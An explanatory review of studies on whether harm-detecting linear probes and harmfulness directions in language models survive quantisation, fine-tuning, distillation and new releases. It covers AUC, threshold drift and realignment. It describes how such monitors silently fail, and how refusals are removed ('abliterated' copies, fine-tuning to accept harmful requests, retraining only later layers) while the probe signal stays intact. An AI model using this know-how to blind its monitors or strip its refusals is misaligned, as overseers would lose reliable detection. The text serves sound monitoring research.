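# Whether a model's learned concept of harm carries over to retrained and distilled successors

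## What would it mean for a concept of harm to carry over to a successor?

A large language model first learns to predict text, and at this stage it is called a base model. Most models that people talk to then go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Along the way, the model acquires some internal way of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers can partly detect that distinction in the numbers the model computes, and anyone can see its effects in what the model refuses.

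Suppose a developer replaces one model, the parent, with another, the successor. The parent has learned a restriction such as "do nothing harmful", and the developer wants the successor to be under the same restriction. The set of requests a model has learned to treat as harmful is the extension of its concept of harm. The restriction applies to the successor as intended only if both models' concepts have the same extension. If the parent's extension includes finding a stranger's home address and the successor's does not, the successor can obey "do nothing harmful" perfectly and still hand over the address.

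### Kinds of successor

How much of a model's concept of harm we should expect to survive depends on how the successor was made. The mildest change is quantisation, which stores the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) at lower precision, often 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. Light fine-tuning is a short bout of extra training, often with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the originals unchanged. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested safety detectors built on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, small open models from Google and Alibaba. The detectors worked almost as well after quantisation, but often considerably worse after fine-tuning. Retraining them recovered most of the loss, so the distinctions they relied on were usually still in the model, in a slightly different place.

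Post-training is a larger change, and it targets refusals directly. Here the parent is the base model, and the successor is the chat model its developer makes from it.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student often starts from the weights of a third model, the base model, so it can inherit a concept of harm from either the base model or the teacher. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four students that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama base models on about 800,000 samples produced with its own R1 model, the teacher. Evidence that such a student kept its base model's concept of harm does not show whether it also learned the teacher's.

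The last kind of successor is a next-generation model, which the developer trains from scratch without reusing any of its predecessor's weights. Any similarity between the two has to come from similar data and post-training, and even the format of their internal representations may differ.

### Directions, probes and thresholds

A model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, for each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. Write h(x) for the activation of prompt x at some chosen layer and token. The simplest way to look for harm in these vectors is to average them over n harmful prompts, average them over m harmless prompts, and subtract:

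r = (1/n) Σ h(harmful prompt) − (1/m) Σ h(harmless prompt)

This difference in means is the harmfulness direction, r. Cosine similarity measures how closely the parent's r and the successor's r align. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Because r is estimated from a finite batch of prompts, the cosine between parent and successor can fall below 1 even if nothing changed. If one splits a batch in half and computes r on each half with the same model, the expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d (Varshney, 2026, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*). Here n is the number of prompts per class, d is the length of the activation, and ρ is the distance between the two class averages in units of the typical spread per entry. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 256 prompts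 per class, the expected cosine is between 0.978 and 0.994, depending on the layer. A cosine of 0.98 between parent and successor could therefore come from a real rotation or from sampling noise alone, and readers can't tell which without knowing n.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a prompt from the model's activation on it. A linear probe computes a score, s(x) = w·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the activation on prompt x. Researchers choose w and b to separate labelled examples. A frozen probe is one that researchers fit on the parent and apply unchanged to the successor.

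AUC and the false-positive rate measure different aspects of a probe's performance. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Using the probe as an alarm also requires a threshold, and the alarm flags every prompt that scores at or above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the alarm flags.

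A classifier can also reach a high AUC without detecting harm. In one popular pairing of test sets, the harmful prompts all end with a full stop and the harmless ones typically don't, so a classifier that looked only at final punctuation would separate the two sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, strips the final punctuation for this reason.

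Probes show that information is present in the activations. Whether the model uses it is another matter, and for that researchers turn to steering: they add a multiple of a direction to the activations, or remove the component along it, and watch what the model does. (Crosscoders, which learn a dictionary of features on two models at once, are a more elaborate alternative to single directions.)

### Recognising harm and refusing

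Whether a model refuses a request can differ from whether it internally represents the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed this in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Chat models wrap each request in a template, which adds a few marker tokens after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests after they deleted these markers. This led them to compare activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they were close to those for accepted requests. The activations thus reflect harm first and the decision a few tokens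 later. The first position yields a harmfulness direction and the second a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between the two in Llama 2 is only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so we can't distinguish the two by refusal rates alone. The researchers therefore told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answers "No" both without steering and with the refusal direction added, but answers "Certainly" with the harmfulness direction added.

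The cake example is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that can express refusal. The bomb example is better evidence. When the user wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly" without steering, and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". A direction that represented harm should have left that answer unchanged. In the discussion under a LessWrong post with the paper's title, the researchers describe the refusal direction as fairly shallow, a push towards the words the model usually uses to refuse.

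Refusal is also not specific to harm, since models decline questions they can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in retrained versions of them. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they aligned most closely. A refusal direction that survives retraining therefore partly reflects a general tendency to refuse.

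Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. In a successor, the concept's extension could therefore change for privacy but not for violence, and a single direction averaged across categories might hardly show the difference.

### Four tests, from geometry to conduct

"The concept carried over" can mean at least four things:

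1. Same direction: the harmfulness directions of parent and successor agree as closely as sampling noise allows.
2. Same ranking: the two models order prompts from least to most harmful in the same way.
3. Same line: the cut between harmful and harmless falls between the same prompts.
4. Same use: the successor refuses the requests that its parent refused, or otherwise acts on the distinction as its parent did.

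Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next. For example, if two harmful prompts traded activations, the average over harmful prompts would stay the same, and so would the direction, but the two prompts would swap places in the ranking. AUC would also stay the same, since it only compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. Most studies report AUC, but an unchanged AUC is weaker evidence that the concept carried over than an unchanged ranking.

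The direction can also turn without making a frozen probe much worse. In Tsatsos's four model families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it turned by 17° to 35° between base model and successor, while the probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on a prompt set whose safe half is full of alarming words. The probe can still work because its score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along w, and a direction that turns by 35° still has 82% of its length along the old axis.

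Larger angles are harder to interpret, and an angle alone shows little about whether the concept carried over. In a study of 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, Llorente-Saguer found that Gemma-3's base and chat directions lay 73° apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, the base direction detected 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction. But the paper also reports an average angle of about 73° between directions extracted from the same model and layer by two methods. The directions from both methods still ranked prompts well, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

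A successor can rank prompts in the same order as its parent but put different prompts over the threshold for harm. In the invented scores below, the successor gives every prompt exactly 2 points more than the parent does, and the threshold is 5 for both.

| Request | Label | Parent's score | Successor's score | Flagged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake sourdough bread | harmless | 0.4 | 2.4 | neither |
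| Kill a frozen Python process | harmless | 1.6 | 3.6 | neither |
| Summarise the history of nerve agents | harmless | 2.7 | 4.7 | neither |
| List cleaning products that must not be mixed | harmless | 3.4 | 5.4 | successor only |
| Find an ex-partner's new address | harmful | 4.1 | 6.1 | successor only |
| Open a lock after losing the key | harmless | 4.6 | 6.6 | successor only |
| Forge a doctor's note | harmful | 5.3 | 7.3 | both |
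| Write an email that poses as a bank | harmful | 6.2 | 8.2 | both |
| Track a colleague's phone in secret | harmful | 7.4 | 9.4 | both |
| Build a pipe bomb | harmful | 8.5 | 10.5 | both |

The probe ranks the prompts in the same order in both models, so the AUC is also the same. Of the 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, only one (the address and the lock) is ranked the wrong way round, which gives an AUC of 24/25, or 0.96. But the probe flags four prompts in the parent and seven in the successor, and false positives rise from none of the five harmless prompts to two. If the scores had shifted 2 points the other way, the probe would have flagged only the phone and the bomb.

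Varshney ran the same exercise on a larger constructed data set. The shift left AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above chance. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the same effect in real models, using open models of up to 9 billion parameters.

It is less clear whether such a shift changes the concept. In the table, moving the successor's threshold to 7 restores exactly the parent's four flags. If the successor's later layers have adjusted to the higher numbers in the same way, only the scale has changed, and whoever runs the probe needs to recalibrate it. If the later layers still react at 5, the successor will resist answering the question about cleaning products. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's behavior.

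A model's conduct can also change while its line between harmful and harmless stays the same. Activations at a given layer depend only on that layer and the ones before it. If a developer retrains only the layers after the one the probe reads, every probe score stays the same, but the resulting model can still be one that refuses nothing.

A model can go on distinguishing harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" copies of open chat models, in which they have edited the weights to remove the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer found that a harmfulness direction from the original chat model lost at most 0.003 of AUC on such a copy. This shows only that harmful prompts still tend to score above harmless ones; the full ranking and the line between harmful and harmless may both have changed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests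 and also found the internal signal of harm largely unchanged. Varshney points to a similar mismatch between separate studies of quantisation, one in which probe rankings barely moved and another in which refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points at 4 bits.

For a newly pretrained successor, conduct may be the only one of the four that can be compared directly. Shire and Kim left the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 out of their study because the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. Cosine similarity is undefined between such vectors, and a frozen probe from one model can't be applied to the other. The two models could still refuse exactly the same requests.

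## Does a harm detector trained on one model still work on its successor?

In 2026, Tsatsos and Duan each tested frozen probes on successor models and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Tsatsos found that a probe trained on a base model works about as well on the chat and distilled models made from it. Duan found that brief fine-tuning often spoils a probe. However, their results roughly agree on the one prompt set they both used.

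### From base model to chat and distilled models

Tsatsos started from four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors in the study, the chat model its developer released and the model DeepSeek distilled from R1. The probe is a logistic regression on activations from one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos fed in the prompts as raw text, without a chat template, so that all three models in a family processed the same tokens.

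The prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark for identifying models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe requests that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe requests that use the same words, so a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. A probe could still do well by learning which phrases go with which label. To prevent this, Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each kind of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. The AUCs below are averages over the eight choices of test group.

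| Base model | AUC on base model | Successor | AUC of frozen probe | AUC of successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | | chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
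| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The average changes range from a loss of 0.011 on the distilled Llama to a gain of 0.027 on the 14B chat model. These averages are imprecise because they come from only 450 prompts. Tsatsos's 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045, and even that interval is too narrow, because any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups. A second test on OR-Bench, which also measures excessive refusal and which the probes were not trained on, makes the result more convincing. On about 2,000 of its prompts, AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

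The last column shows how far the harmfulness direction rotated between the base model and its successor. The size of this rotation is a poor guide to how well the probe works. Among distilled models, the four largest rotations, all above 30°, came with changes in probe performance between −0.011 and +0.010, while the two smallest, both about 17°, came with gains of 0.006 and 0.027.

The rotation also doesn't have much to do with harm. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of them cover every way of dividing the eight prompt groups into two halves. The other three sort prompts by length, by whether the first word is "How", and by whether any later word has a capital letter. In three of the four families, distillation turned the harmfulness direction a little further than any of those 35 directions, and in the fourth a little less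 than any of them. The direction for prompt length turned further than the harmfulness direction in every family. Distillation seems to rearrange the activations quite generally.

Tsatsos also tested the probe on successors that their developers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its AUC changed by at most 0.002, which is unsurprising because the activations had hardly changed (the average cosine between a prompt's old and new activations was at least 0.9998).

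### How much should a rotation cost?

We can work out what a rotation ought to do to a frozen probe if we make some simplifying assumptions. Suppose that in the successor, the activations of harmful and harmless prompts form two round Gaussian clouds, with the same spread σ in every direction. The centres of the clouds are a distance Δ apart, along a unit vector u. A probe with unit weight vector w gives each prompt the score w·h, so the average scores of the two classes differ by Δ(w·u), which is Δ cos θ if θ is the angle between w and u. Because the clouds are round, the scores within each class have spread σ whichever way w points. The class separation, in units of that spread, is therefore

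d′ = (Δ/σ) cos θ

The successor's own probe points along u, so its separation is Δ/σ. A frozen probe at an angle θ to u has a separation of (Δ/σ) cos θ.

To compare this with the data, we need to turn separation into AUC. Take one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, and AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

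AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For the distilled Llama-3.1-8B, the successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to d′ = 2.09. The direction turned by 35.1°, so the frozen probe should have a d′ of 2.09 × cos 35.1° = 1.71. The predicted AUC is therefore about 0.886, and Tsatsos observed 0.897.

So even after a 35° turn, the probe's AUC should be only 0.044 below that of a probe trained on the successor. It should be only 0.022 below the probe's own AUC on the base model (0.908), because the distilled model separates the two classes better than the base model did. On all eight successors, a new probe did better than the base model's probe did on the base model.

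The frozen probe did better than predicted on all four distilled models, including the distilled Llama. It kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. On the chat models, it kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others. The intervals are wide (±19 percentage points for the distilled Llama), and Tsatsos presents the pattern as exploratory.

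If the pattern is real, a likely explanation is that the clouds are not round. Adding a vector v perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w to an activation h leaves the probe's score unchanged, since w·(h + v) = w·h. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so they can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that don't affect the score of any probe in a given set. The paper proves that if the probes on two models can compute the same set of scores, the two activation spaces are equivalent once these directions are removed.

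If post-training pushes the harmful cloud sideways, perpendicular to w, by 0.7 times the original distance between the clouds, the harmfulness direction turns by 35°, but every score from the frozen probe stays the same. With round clouds, a new probe could also use the sideways gap, and the frozen probe would have only 82% of the new probe's separation. That figure rises to 94% if prompts of both classes already vary twice as much sideways as along w, because the sideways gap is then not much use for telling them apart.

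### After light fine-tuning

Duan trained four kinds of probe on two parent chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes. The first detects harmful requests, using labels from the WildGuardMix dataset, and the second detects personal information. The third, a "high-stakes" probe, uses synthetic prompts about situations where more or less is at risk. Duan calls the fourth "refusal-compliance".

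The parents then went through up to twelve updates. Five were kinds of quantisation. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan made three more by merging each of these fine-tunes into the model's weights, and the last by fine-tuning a quantised model on refusals, a combination known as QLoRA. With six layers and five training samples per probe, this produced 2,520 combinations, or cells.

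Duan counts a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Of the 840 quantised cells, 16 (1.9%) had one. Among fine-tuned cells, the rate was 43% for LoRA, merged or not, and 54% for QLoRA. About one in seven fine-tuned cells had a final AUC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. The contrast holds for any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, with large drops in fewer than 7% of quantised cells and more than 35% of cells in each fine-tuned group.

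The kind of probe mattered too:

| Probe | Median AUC on parent | Cells with a large drop | Share of separation a probe must lose for AUC to fall by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 19% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% | 22% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 29% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 8% | 35% |

The last column comes from applying the AUC formula above to the median probe. The probes with the highest initial AUC had the most separation to spare, and they also rarely dropped. The sevenfold difference between personal information and refusal-compliance may therefore come partly, though probably not entirely, from the scale on which Duan measured it. Duan suggests that information as specific as a phone number might occupy directions that fine-tuning displaces easily, and points out that two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly retrained how the model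 handles personal information.

These percentages make the probes look somewhat more reliable than they are, because a third of each probe's cells are quantised ones, where large drops were rare. Quantisation accounts for only 16 large drops in total, so the harmfulness probe must have had a large drop in 50% to 54% of its fine-tuned cells.

Bakker and Louizos repeated the experiment in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). On Qwen2.5-3B, frozen probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after small LoRA and QLoRA updates that taught the model to refuse. The average loss stayed below 0.05 in every setting on this model when the probes combined six layers and represented each prompt by its angular distance from a set of reference prompts. Duan's result therefore appears in more than one pipeline, but it may depend on the type of probe.

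### Why do the results disagree?

Start with the prompts. Duan's "refusal-compliance" probe has a misleading name, because it doesn't measure whether the model refuses. It separates the safe from the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which is exactly what Tsatsos's probes do. Its median change in AUC was −0.005. On XSTest, then, both researchers found that frozen probes usually survive. (Duan's XSTest probes start from a much higher AUC, 0.993 against 0.88 to 0.93, probably because Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompt that it had never seen.)

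Duan's harmfulness probe did much worse. WildGuardMix alone can't explain this. Shire and Kim also used it, along with another dataset, Aegis 2.0, to test frozen probes on 16 updates between public models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters. These included base models and their chat versions, successive releases such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and single steps of post-training. In the 18 combinations of update and dataset that they focus on, AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

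Light fine-tuning surprisingly does more damage than 800,000 samples of distillation, but LoRA on its own is evidently not enough to break a probe. Shire and Kim tested whether narrow LoRA training distorts a model in a way that a broad release does not. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on general instructions and on two safety datasets for 25 to 400 steps, using adapters of the same size as Duan's. No probe went stale on average at the layer they had selected, though one came close, losing 0.047 after 25 steps on safety data that overlapped with the test prompts.

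The choice of layer explains a little more. Duan tested six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, picked the layer that worked best on the parent. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUC fall by up to 0.106, or 0.157 with a probe allowed to fit its training data more closely. But only two of 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer met Duan's criteria for a large drop or an unusable probe.

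The remaining possible explanation is the choice of token. Duan used only the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, whereas Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the whole user message. Half of Shire and Kim's updates used chat templates without lowering AUC, so the chat format alone is probably not the cause. But at the last token the model is about to begin its reply, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect the decision to refuse more than the harmfulness of the request. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reply differently, so it should change activations most at that point. One of Duan's checks is consistent with this. In 12 cells, probes on response activations lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompt activations.

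This is the best available explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. The studies differ in their models and fine-tuning data as well as in the tokens they use. The XSTest probe also still worked at the last token, perhaps because its classes were so well separated to begin with.

### Did the distinction disappear or move?

When a frozen probe fails, the successor either no longer represents the distinction or represents it in a different place. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the median retrained probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the two classes can still be separated in the successor. But retraining uses the labels again, so it would also pick up a distinction that the successor had newly learned.

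Duan's other repair avoids this problem. It takes a set of unlabelled prompts, records each one's activation in both parent and successor, and fits a linear map A from the successor's activations to the parent's. The frozen probe then scores A·h(x) instead of h(x). Duan tried this in 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111.

"Repaired" has a generous definition here: the probe has to regain half of the AUC it lost, or get above 0.70. In practice, the probes did much better than that. Harmfulness probes went back to between 0.954 and 0.958, from 0.951 on the parent, and personal-information probes to between 0.853 and 0.861, from 0.855. Duan also tried random rotations, and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, and these made the probes worse. (A high AUC doesn't put the threshold back in the right place, and Shire and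 Kim found that realignment often fails to.)

The map is fitted without harm labels, so this is better evidence that the parent's distinction survived than retraining the probe would be. It shows that one can reconstruct the parent's scores from the successor's activations. How strongly this bears on harm depends on what the parent's probe was responding to. If it was responding to certain words, the successor only needs to track those words for the reconstruction to work.

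There is also evidence that post-training leaves other kinds of information in place. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked the base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B for numbers that chat models tend to refuse to give, such as the average IQ in an occupation. They trained linear probes to predict each base model's answer from its activations on a neutral sentence that only named the occupation. They then applied these probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with the answers the chat models gave when jailbroken (tricked into answering).

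The base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model for many questions about countries and occupations, but often did considerably worse for political figures and invented names. The chat models also seem to use the information the probes detect. When Shrivastava and Holtzman had them compare pairs of occupations, Gemma-2-9B's rankings by IQ and by share of women correlated above 0.7 with the chat-model probes' predictions.

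Tsatsos cites this as the closest precedent for transferring a probe to a chat model, but these probes predict the answer to a refused question, not whether the model treats the question as harmful. A chat model could keep the same answers while treating a different set of questions as harmful.

### What do the probes detect?

A probe that responds to wording will transfer easily, because any successor has to represent the words in its prompt. Its success on both models does not show whether they share a concept of harm.

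The most striking example is Maruyama and Pace's exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted it as a post to LessWrong, where an automated filter rejected it under the site's rule against text written or edited by a language model. The study therefore deserves less weight than the others, although they did release their code and the directions they found.

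Maruyama and Pace took 39 snapshots of the model, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model, and computed harmfulness directions at each. The harmful prompts came from the BeaverTails dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. AUC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, when the model had learned too little to have a concept of harm. Even random weights give different words different activations, so the directions could separate the prompts by vocabulary. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts to avoid the training vocabulary, AUC at the early snapshots fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. AUC on the reworded prompts then rose during training, with some abrupt jumps, and was high after post-training.

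Frozen directions from the first 1,000 to 10,000 steps of pretraining worked on later pretraining snapshots but got considerably worse after post-training, whereas directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both. In a separate test, adding directions from late pretraining to the finished chat model's activations changed its refusals modestly, and adding directions from the post-trained snapshots had a much stronger effect. This suggests that a usable harmfulness direction forms well before post-training and survives it. But the cross-snapshot comparison used the original prompts rather than the reworded ones, so it has the same weakness as the AUC of 0.9 at the start.

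In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied the problem more systematically, using Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets the probes were trained on. However, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, with no access to the model, was 84% to 100% accurate.

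Wang and colleagues then made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for bomb-making instructions. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the harmless requests in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned to detect the typical phrasing of harmful prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Base models and chat models had much the same problem, so a probe of this kind could transfer from one to the other and still make these errors.

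This is strong evidence against these probes, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. The training data contained no harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, so training did not require the probes to distinguish harm from style. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so they could make the distinction that the probes had missed.

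The obvious remedy is to train on prompts whose wording doesn't give the label away. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, report that on several public safety datasets a probe on Qwen2.5-7B nearly reaches its best performance with 32 labelled examples, so they built new datasets from pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks which home printer can produce convincing twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. They used these datasets to train a separate probe for each of 20 base models, so their results don't show whether a frozen probe would still separate such pairs in a successor model.

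XSTest is a small dataset of the same kind, which makes Tsatsos's results more informative than most. Tsatsos's best text-only classifier, which used short strings of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728. The base-model probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20, and the frozen probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.21 on the distilled models. What the probes detect beyond simple text patterns therefore carried over to the successors.

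The probes' advantage over the text classifier is smaller on OR-Bench. The text classifier scores 0.640 and the base-model probes score 0.669 to 0.840, with the Llama-3.1-8B probe ahead by only 0.03. On the distilled models, the frozen probes lead by 0.07 to 0.19. Both the probes and the text classifier were trained on XSTest, and both did worse on OR-Bench, whose prompts other people wrote using a different method.

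The probes' mistakes on OR-Bench show that, to a considerable extent, they detect the appearance of harm. At a threshold score of 0, which corresponds to a predicted 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, the base-model probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 59% to 81% of the prompts that OR-Bench labels toxic. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful and are not. This tendency carried over to the distilled models, where the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts.

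## Does the successor draw the line between harmful and harmless in the same place?

Distillation hardly changed how well Tsatsos's frozen probes ranked prompts, but at a fixed threshold the probes flagged more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. AUC does not detect this change because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a uniform shift can move prompts across the threshold without changing their order.

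### How much can a shift do?

Suppose the parent's scores for harmless prompts are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If scores for harmful prompts have mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the threshold flags 75% of those. The table shows how these rates change if the successor's scores all differ from the parent's by the same constant and the threshold stays at 2.33.

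| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |

Adding 1 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.33. Many more harmless prompts score between 1.33 and 2.33 than above 2.33, so the false-positive rate rises ninefold. Subtracting 1 from every score cuts the original rate to about a twenty-third. An upward shift of 1 has a smaller relative effect on a looser threshold. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts in the parent would flag 26% after the shift, a fivefold rise.

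A wider spread in the scores of harmless prompts also makes the threshold flag more of them. If the spread grows from 1 to 1.3 while the mean stays at 0, the threshold flags 3.7% of harmless prompts. If the mean also rises to 1, it flags 15%.

### Frozen thresholds on real updates

Shire and Kim looked for such shifts in 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates. They set each threshold on the parent so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts it had not been trained on. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the successor. Because a 1% threshold depends on only about ten out of 1,000 prompts, they reshuffled the harmless prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

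The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first phase's nine comparisons, and in the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by a factor of 1.6. Seven of the nine used the Aegis 2.0 prompts. Six of those compared a base model with its chat version, and one compared the base model Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The other two repeated the Mistral and Llama-3 chat updates with prompts from WildGuardMix. The largest rise was between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B v0.1, where the share of harmless Aegis prompts flagged went from 1.01% to 15.12%. In that comparison, AUC fell from 0.9170 to 0.9112, the largest change in AUC in any of the 18 comparisons.

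The share of harmful prompts caught also rose in that update, from 39.6% to 79.1%, as it did every time the false-positive rate doubled. An upward shift of all scores would produce this pattern. The probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, but many more prompts now scored above the frozen threshold.

The second phase covered updates to chat models and single steps of post-training, all with WildGuardMix. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example replies, and DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute's own post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the false-positive rate after each update divided by the rate before it, for two probes. The main probe averages activations over the user's message, and the other reads only the last token of the prompt.

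| Update | What else changed | False positives, after ÷ before | Same, last token | Harmful prompts flagged (main probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | position settings | 0.055 | 0.045 | 73.8% → 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct → 3.1 | position settings, system prompt | 2.25 | 0.50 | 77.3% → 83.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct → 2.5 | system prompt | 1.03 | 0.24 | 74.3% → 69.7% |
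| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | position settings | 1.17 | 0.79 | 73.2% → 74.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B base → SFT | chat template added | 5.87 | 0.53 | 71.0% → 89.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B SFT → DPO | nothing | 1.05 | 1.15 | 82.9% → 83.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B DPO → final | nothing | 1.06 | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT → DPO | nothing | 0.78 | 1.14 | 82.5% → 77.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO → final | nothing | 0.91 | 0.75 | 82.8% → 81.4% |

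### The Mistral update

The first row of the table is the only comparison in which the main probe became much more permissive. The frozen probe caught 73.8% of the harmful prompts on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 but only 36.5% on v0.2. False positives fell even more steeply, from about 60 of the 6,000 harmless test prompts to three or four. AUC fell only slightly, from 0.9776 to 0.9733.

These numbers are close to the top row of the toy example, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 75% to 37%. A drop of roughly one spread in every score would be enough to explain the change. A developer who checked only AUC would not have noticed that the monitor was catching half as many harmful prompts as before.

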